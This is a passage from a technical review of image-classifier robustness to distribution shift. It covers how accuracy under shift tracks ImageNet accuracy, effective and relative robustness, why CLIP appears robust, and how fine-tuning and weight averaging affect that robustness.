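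Several things besides missing context lower the scores on crops. Many tight crops show small objects that blur when enlarged, and EVA-02 loses only 10.8 points when the crop shows the largest object. A whole image also counts as correct if the model predicts any of its valid classes, while a crop usually has only one valid class. Even the crops with context, which keep most of the picture, lower scores by 10 to 14 points. The 20-point difference between EVA-02's two main scores is not due to context alone, because the third set leaves out objects whose boxes overlap. SigLIP 2's 13-point lead over EVA-02 on tight crops is more informative, since both models were tested on the same images. It suggests that supervised training on ImageNet leaves a model worse at recognising small, isolated objects.

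### When context is legitimate evidence

People also use context to recognise objects. The annotators for ReImageNet could recognise some objects of a few dozen pixels, such as a wheel on a distant van, only from the rest of the scene. Xiao and colleagues note that a background can be necessary when the object is blurred or distorted. Ignoring the background can also reduce accuracy. When they trained a model on objects with random backgrounds, it became more accurate on images with misleading backgrounds but less accurate on ordinary photographs.

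A cue is acceptable if its link with the class will still hold where people use the model. In satellite images, texture may be the main difference between a field and a residential area, and Burgert and colleagues found that models for such images rely on it more than models for everyday photographs do. Snow is good evidence for a polar bear in the Arctic but not in a zoo. The carton watermark comes from how some sellers post their pictures, so there is little reason to expect it in pictures of cartons generally.

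The strength of the cue also matters. In the UrbanCars example, odds of 361 to 1 are correct for the training pictures but badly wrong on a street where any type of car may appear anywhere. A model that used the background only to decide unclear cases would lose little accuracy there. The fault is clearer when the background overrides an object in plain view, or when a bird feeder alone produces the answer "hummingbird".

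A model that can read text in an image can reasonably use the label on a packet to identify what is inside, but the same ability could mislead it when the text has nothing to do with the object. Volkov and colleagues marked 284 single-class validation images in which the object can be identified only by reading text. The largest SigLIP 2 got 96.1% of these right, 6.4 points above its average for single-class images, while EfficientNetV2 got 82.0%, 6.7 points below its own average.

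## Predicting accuracy under shift from ImageNet accuracy

The derived test sets change very different things about an image, but ordinary classifiers rank in nearly the same order on many of them as on ImageNet. For some natural shifts, a model's ImageNet accuracy predicts its accuracy on the new images quite closely. A training method that raises ImageNet accuracy will therefore usually raise accuracy under shift too, which makes it hard to tell whether the method has made the model more robust.

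Taori, Dave and colleagues (*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, 2020) plotted the ImageNet accuracy of 78 ordinary models against their accuracy on new photographs. A straight line fitted the points almost perfectly for ImageNetV2, with an r² of 1.00 (1 is a perfect fit). It fitted nearly as well for ObjectNet and for single frames from ImageNet-Vid-Robust, with an r² of 0.95 for each. Miller, Taori and colleagues (*Accuracy on the Line*, 2021) found an r² of 0.996 for ImageNetV2 with 219 models.

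These lines appear after the accuracies are rescaled. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a line in plain percentages must bend or stop. The probit scale replaces an accuracy a with Φ⁻¹(a), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that lies below z. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. Recht and colleagues found that a line fits the ImageNetV2 results better on this scale than in plain percentages. Taori and colleagues used the logit scale, which is very similar.

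### A derivation from image difficulty

Recht and colleagues use a simple model to show how such a line could arise. A classifier with skill s gets an image of difficulty t right with probability Φ(s − t), which is 50% when skill equals difficulty and 84% when skill is higher by 1. The difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ.

Φ(s − t) is the probability that a standard normal random number z is at most s − t, or equivalently that z + t is at most s. Since z and t are independent and normal, their sum is normal too, with mean μ and variance σ² + 1. The classifier's accuracy on the whole test set is therefore

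accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

On the probit scale, this becomes

p = (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)

A second test set has its own mean and standard deviation, but the classifier's skill stays the same. Solving the equation for the first set gives s = μ₁ + p₁√(σ₁² + 1), and putting this into the equation for the second gives

p₂ = u × p₁ + v

u = √(σ₁² + 1) / √(σ₂² + 1)

v = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₂² + 1)

Both u and v depend only on the test sets, so all classifiers lie on the same line.

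Suppose σ is 1 for both sets and the mean difficulty rises from 0 in the first to 0.5 in the second. Then u is 1 and v is −0.5/√2, or about −0.354. Between the first set and the second, one classifier's accuracy falls from 50% to 36.2%, another's from 76% to 63.8%, and a third's from 90% to 82.3%. The best classifier loses 7.7 points and the weakest loses 13.8, although both follow the same rule, so a smaller drop in percentage points does not by itself show that a model is more robust.

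Recht and colleagues stress that they do not offer this model as the true explanation, and that other curves in place of Φ would also produce a line. The model assumes that a single number describes an image's difficulty for every classifier, and that another describes a classifier's skill on every test set. ImageNet-A clearly violates the first assumption, because its images were chosen to be hard for ResNet-50 in particular. A classifier trained on many drawings would violate the second on ImageNet-Sketch.

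### A derivation that predicts exceptions

Miller and colleagues derive a line from a model that has no notion of difficulty. Each image is a point in a high-dimensional space, and the images of two classes form two round clouds. A linear classifier separates the clouds with a flat boundary. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds' centres by α and the spread of each cloud by γ, and moves the centres along a random direction.

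In so many dimensions, a random direction is almost certainly close to parallel with the boundary of any classifier that was trained without knowledge of it. Moving the centres this way therefore has almost no effect on accuracy, which leaves

p₂ ≈ (α/γ) × p₁

With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier that scored 90% before the shift scores about 81.5% after it.

This version also suggests three cases in which the line should fail. In an adversarial attack, an attacker who knows the classifier can choose a direction that harms it. Extra training data may contain information about the direction and give a model higher accuracy under shift than the line predicts. The line can also fail if the shift changes the shape of the clouds as well as their size.

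Miller and colleagues tested the last prediction on CIFAR-10. With ordinary Gaussian noise, which is equally strong in every direction, a line fitted the models' accuracies poorly (R² = 0.44). With noise that had the same correlations between pixels as the images themselves, R² rose to 0.93. This supports the prediction about shape, though real images are far more complicated than two clouds.

### Effective and relative robustness

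Taori and colleagues use the line as a baseline. They fit it to ordinary models and measure how far any other model lies above or below it:

effective robustness = accuracy under shift − accuracy the line predicts from ImageNet accuracy

A method can score well on this measure by lowering ImageNet accuracy a lot and accuracy under shift a little. They therefore add a comparison with the same model trained without the method:

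relative robustness = accuracy under shift with the method − accuracy under shift without it

The table applies both to invented models, using the line from the example with u = 1 and v = −0.354.

| Model | ImageNet | Shifted set | Line's prediction | Effective robustness | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.0% | 63.8% | 63.8% | 0 | – |
| With method A | 80.0% | 68.7% | 68.7% | 0 | +4.9 |
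| With method B | 70.0% | 60.0% | 56.8% | +3.2 | −3.8 |
| With method C | 76.0% | 67.0% | 63.8% | +3.2 | +3.2 |

Method A improves accuracy on the shifted images, but no more than any other way of reaching 80% on ImageNet would. With method B, accuracy drops less than expected on the shifted images, but it is still lower there than without the method. Taori and colleagues count a method as useful for robustness only if both numbers are positive, as with method C. Someone choosing a model for the shifted images needs neither number and can just compare the models' accuracy on those images.

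### What happened to 204 models

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 models under 213 test conditions, which included seven natural shifts, 38 kinds of corruption, stylized images and adversarial perturbations. They list 78 ordinary models, 86 that use a robustness method such as adversarial training or special data augmentation, and 30 trained on much more data. (These groups add up to only 194.) When a test set covered only some of ImageNet's classes, they computed ImageNet accuracy on only those classes.

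On ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, the robustness methods mostly left models on the line. Among models more accurate than ResNet-50, the main exceptions had trained on more data. On ImageNetV2, Noisy Student, which used 300 million extra images, lost 7.5 points of accuracy instead of the 8.6 predicted by the line. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and models trained on a billion Instagram images reached 1.5.

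These gains are small for so much data, and they were not consistent. A ResNet-101 trained on the same 300 million images as Noisy Student had an effective robustness of −0.2 points. Taori and colleagues also trained models on subsets of ImageNet, some with as little as 1/32 of the training images and others with only 500, 250 or 125 classes. Accuracy changed, but the models stayed on the line. The group attributes the gains to more diverse data, which fits these results, but it did not measure diversity. The subsets were also all smaller than ImageNet, so they cannot show what happens when a training set grows far beyond it.

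Adversarial training shows why relative robustness is needed as well as effective robustness. Taori and colleagues predicted worst-frame accuracy on ImageNet-Vid-Robust from accuracy on the anchor frames. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, so their answers changed less between frames than the fitted line predicted. But the ResNet-50s among them had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points, because they were much less accurate to begin with.

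The trend between ImageNet and ImageNet-A accuracy bends at ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy. Models below that level score near chance on ImageNet-A, while above it each extra percentage point on ImageNet comes with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. One would expect this bend because ImageNet-A is made of images that ResNet-50 misclassified.

### Does robustness to altered images carry over to natural shifts?

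Altered images are much easier to make than new photographs are to collect, but Taori and colleagues found that performance on them did not reliably predict robustness to natural shifts. Among models with robustness methods or extra data, the correlation between performance on altered images and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was 0.24 for corruptions and −0.05 for adversarial perturbations. Some individual corruptions, such as blur and changes in brightness, were better predictors than the average over corruptions, but none consistently so. Training on blurred or brightened images also gave models little effective robustness on new photographs.

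Hendrycks and colleagues called the gains from DeepAugment and AugMix on ImageNet-R clear evidence against the hypothesis that robustness methods cannot help with natural shifts. Taori and colleagues had made the weaker claim that the methods of the time usually gave little or no benefit on the test sets then available.

The two groups largely agree on the results for ImageNet-R. When Taori and colleagues added the set to their analysis, they measured an effective robustness of 11.2 points for the combination of DeepAugment and AugMix. One adversarially trained model reached 22.7 points and was 5.7 points more accurate on ImageNet-R than its normally trained counterpart. The groups therefore disagree about augmentation mostly because they chose different test sets.

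DeepAugment and AugMix vary texture and other local details, which also change in ImageNet-R but not systematically in ImageNetV2. Similarly, Hendrycks and colleagues found that accuracy on artificial blur tracked accuracy on 1,000 real blurry photographs they collected from Flickr.

Their other results look much more like those of Taori and colleagues. For StreetView StoreFronts, they trained models to recognise 20 types of business from photographs of shops in the United States, Mexico and Canada. Error rates roughly doubled on shops in France, whichever augmentation they used. French storefronts differ in architecture and design, and none of the augmentations imitates those differences. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that no method they tested helps consistently.

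The choice of measure matters more for their claim that larger models are more robust. ResNet-152 had an error of 58.7% on ImageNet-R, against 63.9% for ResNet-50, and the gap between its errors on renditions and on photographs was 4.1 points smaller. But ResNet-152 is also more accurate on photographs, and the worked example above shows that gaps can shrink as models move up the same line. Taori and colleagues found that changing the architecture usually only moves a model along the line.

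Training with altered images seems to help when the natural shift changes the same image features as the alterations do, as with renditions and real blur. It does little for shifts in geography or for a fresh sample of ordinary photographs. The weak correlation on ImageNetV2 is compatible with a large benefit on ImageNet-R, and neither result is much help in predicting the effect on untested kinds of shift.

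### How general the line is

Miller and colleagues looked for lines well beyond ImageNet, with more than 3,000 trained models. Some of their results:

| Training data | Shifted test set | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a repeat of its collection | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images | Later years, scored on the worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
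| Wildlife photographs, after pretraining on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife photographs only | Cameras in new places | 0.536 | 63 |

On CIFAR-10, even methods that predate deep learning, such as nearest neighbours, lay on the same line as neural networks. Changing a network's size, its training time or the number of training images moved it along the line but not away from it. Pretraining on other data had mixed effects. It left models on the line for satellite images but put them on a different one for wildlife. (CLIP-style models depart from ImageNet's line much more clearly.)

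Failed models can produce a high R². In *Data Curation Matters*, Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to predict from census data whether people earn more than $50,000 a year, and tested them on other US states. When they first turned the data into text embeddings, many of the classifiers gave the same answer for everyone. These classifiers all have the same pair of accuracies, and their overlapping points can create the appearance of a line. This is less likely with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, where a model that always gives one answer scores 0.1%, but it is a reason to look at the plot as well as the R².

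### Equal test accuracy, different accuracy under shift

The clearest exception that Miller and colleagues found is Camelyon17, a dataset of breast tissue used to test tumour detection. The shifted test set comes from a hospital that is absent from the training data and stains and scans its slides differently. Among models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50% (chance level) to 95%.

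Alexander D'Amour and colleagues called the underlying problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). Several rules can fit the training data and the usual test set equally well, and nothing in the training favors the ones that will still work after a shift. Even models that differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training images, can therefore behave differently on new data. Test accuracy does not help in choosing between these models, because it is the same for all of them.

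*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) describes a case in which the models with the highest test accuracy do worse under shift than less accurate ones. This can happen when a spurious cue, such as the background, is linked to a different class in the new data.

They took ten networks trained on Camelyon17, which differed only in their random seed, and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. Within nearly every network, the versions that were slightly more accurate on the training hospitals were less accurate on the new one. To get a wider range of models, they also trained 24 last layers at a time with a penalty for relying on the same features. Among these models, accuracy at the new hospital rose with accuracy at the training hospitals up to a point, then fell. Four of five other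 datasets also showed inverse patterns to some extent.

Teney and colleagues think earlier studies missed this because of the models those studies compared. When they plotted only the last layers trained for ten passes and put all ten networks on one plot, the falling pattern disappeared, because differences between the networks hid the trade-off within each one.

In theory, accuracy under shift can also fall as accuracy on the original distribution rises. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong training labels and nuisance features, which carry no useful information about the class, can together be enough to cause this. They prove a lower bound on the error under shift for linear classifiers. ImageNet has both wrong labels and irrelevant detail, yet accuracy on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet still rises with ImageNet accuracy, so the combination evidently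 does not always reverse the trend.

Teney and colleagues found the inverse correlations on datasets that are not ImageNet shifts, so their results do not refute the lines for ImageNet. But most published ImageNet models come from researchers trying to raise ImageNet accuracy. Models that give up some ImageNet accuracy for better accuracy under shift may be rare in the plots because few people have tried to build or publish them.

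### Small differences in ImageNet accuracy

A line fitted to models whose accuracies range from 40% to 90% can fit very well but still be of little use for choosing between two models whose accuracies differ by one point. In *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ho, Vo and colleagues (2025) compared 3,000 vision transformers with slightly different designs on eight derived test sets. To avoid training each model separately, they extracted the models from three large trained networks. The models' ImageNet accuracies spanned only 1.39 points on average, while their accuracies under shift spanned 3.80 points on average and 11.85 at most.

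Ho and colleagues conclude that ImageNet accuracy might not predict accuracy under shift very well. That seems right within such a narrow range of ImageNet accuracy, but it does not contradict the earlier studies. Correlations usually weaken when all the models are about equally good, because small differences between them then matter more. Where the line is steep, models can also all lie on it and still differ widely under shift. For instance, a difference of 1.39 points on ImageNet could correspond to 11 points or more on ImageNet-A.

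They also found that wider networks, which use longer vectors to represent each part of the image, tended to do better under shift. Increasing the width of one standard transformer from 768 to 840 raised its ImageNet-R accuracy from 41.6% to 48.3%. They did not give the two models' ImageNet accuracies next to these figures, so it is unclear how much of the gain is effective robustness.

### Two measures with the same name

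Some recent papers use "effective robustness" to mean accuracy under shift divided by ImageNet accuracy, which can reverse the ranking given by the original definition. A model with 76% on ImageNet and 63.8% on the shifted set lies exactly on the line from the worked example and has a ratio of 0.84. A model with 90% and 80% is less robust by the original definition, because it lies 2.3 points below the 82.3% that the line predicts, but it has a higher ratio, 0.89. The ratio favours accurate models because it rises along the line even when only general accuracy improves.

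Ponnock explicitly uses the ratio and also reports results under the other definition. The study trained small vision transformers to copy the attention patterns of another network and stopped training at different times. Across 15 such models, the ratio rose almost in step with training time (a correlation of 0.98). Robustness measured as distance from a fitted line fell with training time, with correlations between −0.56 and −0.85 depending on which models were used to fit the line. Accuracy under shift improved with longer training, but more slowly than the line predicted from the gains in ordinary accuracy.

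The comparison between copying attention and ordinary fine-tuning also changed sign for two of the three random seeds. Ponnock's main conclusions are unaffected because they are based on comparisons between models of equal or nearly equal accuracy, which both definitions rank in the same order. The fitted lines are uncertain because they are based on at most 24 models with ordinary accuracies between 82.5% and 89.3%. If a paper reports both raw accuracies, readers can calculate the ratio and, if they have results for enough ordinary models, the distance from the line.

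## How training data changes robustness scores

Until 2021, few models did much better under distribution shift than their ImageNet accuracy predicted. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) then introduced OpenAI's CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned web images and never trained on ImageNet's labels. The best version classified 76.2% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, about as many as an ordinary ResNet-50. On the cartoons, toys and paintings of ImageNet-R, it scored 88.9%, compared with 36.1% for the ResNet-50. Later experiments found that most of this advantage comes from the training images. Web collections contain millions of drawings, so part of it is familiarity with such pictures.

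### CLIP's scores

The table compares CLIP with Noisy Student and FixResNeXt, two supervised models that also used large numbers of extra images. FixResNeXt was first trained on Instagram photographs. For the second row, Radford and colleagues kept CLIP's image features and trained a new last layer on ImageNet.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
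|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 76.2% | 70.1% | 77.2% | 88.9% | 60.2% | 72.3% |
| CLIP, last layer trained on ImageNet | 85.4% | 75.9% | 75.3% | 84.2% | 57.4% | 66.2% |
| Noisy Student | 88.3% | 80.2% | 84.9% | 74.7% | 47.6% | 68.5% |
| FixResNeXt | 86.4% | 78.0% | 68.4% | 80.0% | 59.1% | 57.8% |

Zero-shot CLIP is 10 to 12 points behind the two supervised models on ImageNet but beats both on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet. On ImageNetV2 it trails them, but it scores 5.7 points more than the linear fit for ordinary models predicts (1.11 × 76.2 − 20.2 = 64.4%).

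Better class names raise some of the zero-shot scores. One of the paper's other test sets, made up of YouTube video frames, has a class "person", which ImageNet lacks. Evaluators therefore count "baseball player", "bridegroom" or "scuba diver" as correct for a supervised model, whereas CLIP can use the word "person" itself. CLIP scored 95.2% on these frames with the test set's own class names and 68.7% with its last layer trained on ImageNet. The ImageNet training had no significant effect on this set, so nearly all of the difference comes from the names. On ObjectNet, the names account for 2.3 points of the 6.1-point difference between the first two rows.

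CLIP's advantage is also mostly limited to natural shifts. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP models were generally no more robust than the corresponding ImageNet models on other kinds of shift.

### Testing the possible causes

CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways at once. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) considered five possible causes of its robustness: the number of training images, their source, the captions, the text prompts used at test time, and the contrastive loss, which trains the model to give matching images and captions similar representations and mismatched ones different representations.

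They ruled out the number of images as an explanation using earlier results from Taori and colleagues and Miller and colleagues, who had found that training on random subsets of a dataset changes a model's accuracy but leaves it on the same line.

One research group tested whether training on captions makes a model more robust. The group used the web addresses in an older ImageNet release to retrieve the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 training images. This text contains the class name for 94% of the images. The group trained one ResNet-50 on the images and text, as in CLIP, and another on the same images with class labels. The first scored 31.5% on ImageNet and the second 48.7%, but both fell on roughly the same line relating ImageNet accuracy to accuracy under shift, well below OpenAI's CLIP. Initializing the first model with the text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP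 raised its accuracy but not its effective robustness. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) also found no effective robustness in CLIP-style models trained on these images and captions.

The group also tried the reverse, training on web images with almost no language. They used YFCC-15M, a set of nearly 15 million captioned Flickr photographs, and started from a vision transformer that had learned from the images alone by matching altered copies of the same picture. They then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million photographs whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet class, with that class as the label. The result was close to that of a CLIP model trained on all the captions:

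| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet | Average on shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| Images alone, then class labels | 35.7% | 18.8% |

Both models were more robust than ImageNet models of similar accuracy.

The group tried more than a hundred combinations of prompt templates and class names, including templates made of random words. Some raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy. Mixing random guesses into a model's answers has the same effect. For example, a model with 76% on ImageNet and 63.8% on the shifted set lies on the line from the previous section's example. If random guesses replace half of its answers, its scores fall to about 38% and 31.9%. The line predicts 25.5% on the shifted set for a model with 38% on ImageNet, so effective robustness rises from 0 to 6.4 points even though the model is less accurate on both sets.

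Finally, the group trained models on ImageNet's own images with three other contrastive methods. These models had little or no effective robustness, which left the source of the images as the main cause of the differences in robustness.

The evidence that captions don't explain CLIP's robustness is fairly strong, because the compared models trained on the same images. But those models were only 30% to 50% accurate on ImageNet, and captions might matter more at CLIP's higher accuracy. Fang and colleagues attribute the robustness to a more diverse training distribution, but they did not measure diversity or test which property of the images matters.

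The choice of web images used for training also affects which shifts a model handles well. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) lists results for two CLIP models of the same architecture, one trained on OpenAI's private collection and the other on LAION-400M, a public collection of similar size. Their ImageNet accuracies are close, at 63.4% and 62.9%. OpenAI's model scores higher on ImageNet-A, by 31.4% to 21.6%, while the LAION model scores higher on ImageNet-Sketch, by 49.4% to 42.3%.

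### Training images that resemble the test images

A large web collection may contain the test images themselves. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) points out that outsiders cannot check this for OpenAI's CLIP because its training data are private. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that LAION-400M contains near-duplicates of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, while ImageNet's training set contains near-duplicates of 0.04% of them. A CLIP model trained on LAION was more accurate on sketches that resembled its training images, recognising about 35% of those with no close counterpart and up to 69% of those with a duplicate.

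To find out how much such images contribute, the group retrained CLIP without them:

1. They removed repeated images from LAION, which left about 200 million, and added ImageNet's training images with captions such as "a photo of a whippet".
2. For each test image, they found the most similar ImageNet training image. They measured similarity by the angle between the vectors that a CLIP model produces for two images.
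3. They deleted every web image that was more similar to the test image than that.

In symbols, with s for similarity, t for a test image and z for an ImageNet training image, the rule is

delete web image x if s(t, x) > the largest s(t, z) over all z

The remaining training data are no closer to any test image than ImageNet is.

| Images deleted because they resemble | Number deleted | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
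|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | 0 | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% |
| Any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% |

An ordinary ImageNet model with an accuracy of 68.3% would score about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. CLIP's advantage on the sketches is about 36 points before the deletions and about 31 after, so close matches explain only a small part of that advantage.

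This depends on CLIP's vectors measuring similarity well. When Radford and colleagues looked for duplicates, they found that their model could give two different footballs almost identical vectors and two resized copies of the same furry texture quite different ones, so they built a separate detector. A more serious limitation is that the rule deletes sketches that closely resemble a test image but leaves millions of others. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledge that a model might learn to recognise a sketched dog from sketches of cats and photographs of dogs.

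### Training without drawings

Several of the same researchers then removed drawings and other renditions as a category (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*). They labelled 19,000 random LAION images as natural if the objects kept their fine texture, as renditions if the texture was flat or simplified, or as ambiguous. They trained classifiers on 13,000 of these images and applied them to all 200 million, using a threshold at which 98% of accepted images in a validation sample were correctly classified. This gave them 57 million natural images, mostly photographs, and 16 million renditions.

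By the same strict standard, renditions make up at least 6.4% of the pruned dataset from the 2023 study, or more than ten million pictures, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet's training set. The classifiers also detected photographs in the rendition test sets, so the group made cleaned versions.

They then trained CLIP models on sets of 57 million images. The table shows the models' average accuracy on the cleaned test sets. The photograph column covers five sets, including ImageNet's validation images, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. The rendition column covers seven, including ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

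| Training images | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| 57 million natural images | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million natural images and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Replacing 13 million natural images with renditions more than doubles accuracy on renditions. This is better evidence than the comparison with the random sample, because the natural images differ from that sample in more than the absence of drawings. The strict filter also removed many photographs that it could not classify confidently.

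Measured against a random sample of the same size, the loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the same for larger sets. That is plausible, but OpenAI's collection is seven times as large as the largest set they tested.

The result is compatible with the 2023 study, although they present it as a direct challenge. Having seen many drawings matters a great deal, even though close matches to particular test images matter little. Their claim that web-scale training creates an "illusion" of generalisation goes somewhat too far, because a model that recognises a new sketch after training on other sketches has generalised to a new image, though not to an unfamiliar style. Natural images also helped with renditions, since models trained on more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy.

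Removing renditions did not reduce effective robustness on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, so CLIP's advantage on these sets must have another source. Web photographs may show more varied poses, rooms and viewpoints than those in ImageNet. This would be hard to test in the same way, because it is much less clear which photographs to remove.

### Choosing the reference test set

Effective robustness measures accuracy under shift against what ImageNet accuracy predicts, which treats ImageNet as the familiar data. That is true of a model trained on ImageNet but not of CLIP. An invented example shows what can go wrong:

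| Model | ImageNet | Web photographs | New test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, trained on ImageNet | 70% | 50% | 56.8% |
| B, trained on web photographs | 50% | 70% | 56.8% |

Suppose the line from the previous section's example holds for each model when accuracy is measured on the kind of data it was trained on. The line predicts 56.8% on the new set from an accuracy of 70%, and 36.2% from an accuracy of 50%. Both models score 56.8% on the new set. On ImageNet, model A scores 70% and model B 50%, so with ImageNet as the reference, A has an effective robustness of 0 and B of 20.6 points. With web photographs as the reference, the two values are reversed.

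In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 trained on YFCC-15M, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test set. The YFCC models looked more robust when ImageNet was the reference, but the ImageNet models mostly looked more robust when the reference was a test set drawn from YFCC.

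Their remedy is to predict accuracy under shift from both references at once:

logit(accuracy under shift) = w₁ × logit(accuracy on ImageNet) + w₂ × logit(accuracy on the web test set) + b

Here logit(a) = ln(a / (1 − a)), and the weights w₁, w₂ and b come from fitting the equation to many models. Effective robustness is then the distance from a plane instead of a line. The web images had no class labels, so the group assigned labels by matching captions with ImageNet's class names.

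The next table shows how well the predictions fit 107 models trained on ImageNet, 15 million LAION images or mixtures of the two. It also gives the average effective robustness, in points, of the 14 models trained only on LAION.

| Shifted set | R², ImageNet only | R², both references | Effective robustness, ImageNet only | Effective robustness, both references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
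| ImageNet-R | 0.22 | 0.98 | 9.5 | −0.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.28 | 0.94 | 8.7 | −1.1 |
| ObjectNet | 0.85 | 0.91 | 4.2 | 1.8 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models have no more effective robustness than standard classifiers. Their figures do show that CLIP's accuracy on web images from LAION predicts most of its advantage. But these test images probably include drawings, as the full LAION dataset does, so adjusting for accuracy on them also removes any benefit of training on drawings, even though someone who needs a model to recognise sketches still gets that benefit.

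The conclusion also fits some models less well. CLIP models that the group downloaded, which were also trained on LAION, still lay 7.5 points above the plane on ImageNet-R. Researchers outside OpenAI can't apply the method to the company's own CLIP because they can't draw a test set from its training data.

### Why fine-tuning can reduce robustness

When Radford and colleagues trained CLIP's last layer on ImageNet, its ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points, which they equate with about three years of progress in the field. Accuracy also rose by 5.8 points on ImageNetV2, which closely follows ImageNet's collection procedure. With the class names held constant, accuracy fell on the other four test sets in the table, by 1.9 points on ImageNet-A, 2.8 on ImageNet-Sketch, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 4.7 on ImageNet-R.

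One likely reason is that training on ImageNet rewards shortcuts such as textures and backgrounds, which may be missing or misleading elsewhere. Fine-tuning that updates all the weights may also overwrite features the model learned from the web. Overwriting cannot explain the losses here, because the group left those features unchanged. They suggested that the gain on ImageNet might have come from spurious correlations, but said they had no confident answer.

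Training CLIP's last layer on more examples per class gradually reduced its effective robustness, which had mostly disappeared with the full training set. Ponnock notes that Anders Andreassen and colleagues found a similar decline during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can still slightly raise accuracy under shift, as *TRACER* found on ImageNet-Sketch. According to *Interpreting CLIP*, fine-tuned CLIP models also keep a significant part of their robustness.

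#### Averaging the weights

Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues proposed a simple way to keep more of it in 2022. Their method, WiSE-FT, mixes the weights of the model before and after fine-tuning:

new weights = (1 − α) × weights before + α × weights after

At α = 0 the mixture is the original model, and at α = 1 it is the fine-tuned one. Values in between can combine much of the accuracy gained on ImageNet with much of the original robustness. This works because both sets of weights come from the same starting point. Averaging the weights of two separately trained networks usually produces a network that performs poorly. The mixture is a single network, so classifying an image takes no longer than before.

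Shi and colleagues applied the method to CLIP models that they had trained on LAION and fine-tuned on ImageNet. With ImageNet as the only reference, average effective robustness over four shifted test sets was −1.3 points after ordinary fine-tuning and 8.3 points with averaged weights. Most of the benefit of averaging was on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R. With both ImageNet and LAION as references, the figures were 2.0 and 4.7, so the averaged weights still scored higher, but by a smaller margin.

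Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) point out in *ImageNet-RIB Benchmark* that the best value of α varies. Researchers who choose it by looking at the shifted test sets are tuning on those sets, which makes their scores too optimistic.

#### Adapting to each test image

Test-time adaptation adjusts the model, or only its predictions, as the test images arrive, without using ImageNet's labels. Huang and colleagues compared more than 20 such methods on a CLIP model. One of the best, TPS, makes many altered copies of an image, keeps those with the most confident predictions and shifts the class-name vectors to make the combined prediction more certain. It raised average accuracy on four natural shifts from 57.2% to 63.0% and ImageNet accuracy from 66.7% to 70.3%, but accuracy on corrupted images rose by only 2 points. Using more copies helped more than taking more adjustment steps, so much of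 the benefit seems to come from using several versions of the image.

### Larger pretraining sets and further fine-tuning

People who fine-tune a model often have a small, specialised dataset, which makes ImageNet a rather favourable case. Hwang and colleagues therefore fine-tuned models on one derived test set at a time and tested them on the others. They used eight sets, including ImageNet-C and two made by turning validation images into cartoons and drawings. For each fine-tuning set, they calculated

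robustness improvement = average over the other sets of (accuracy after fine-tuning − accuracy before)

The next table gives the accuracy of five vision transformers before this step. All have the same architecture and were trained on ImageNet-1k, but four were first trained on a larger dataset. ImageNet-21k is a version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes, and LAION-2B contains about 2 billion images.

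| First training set | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
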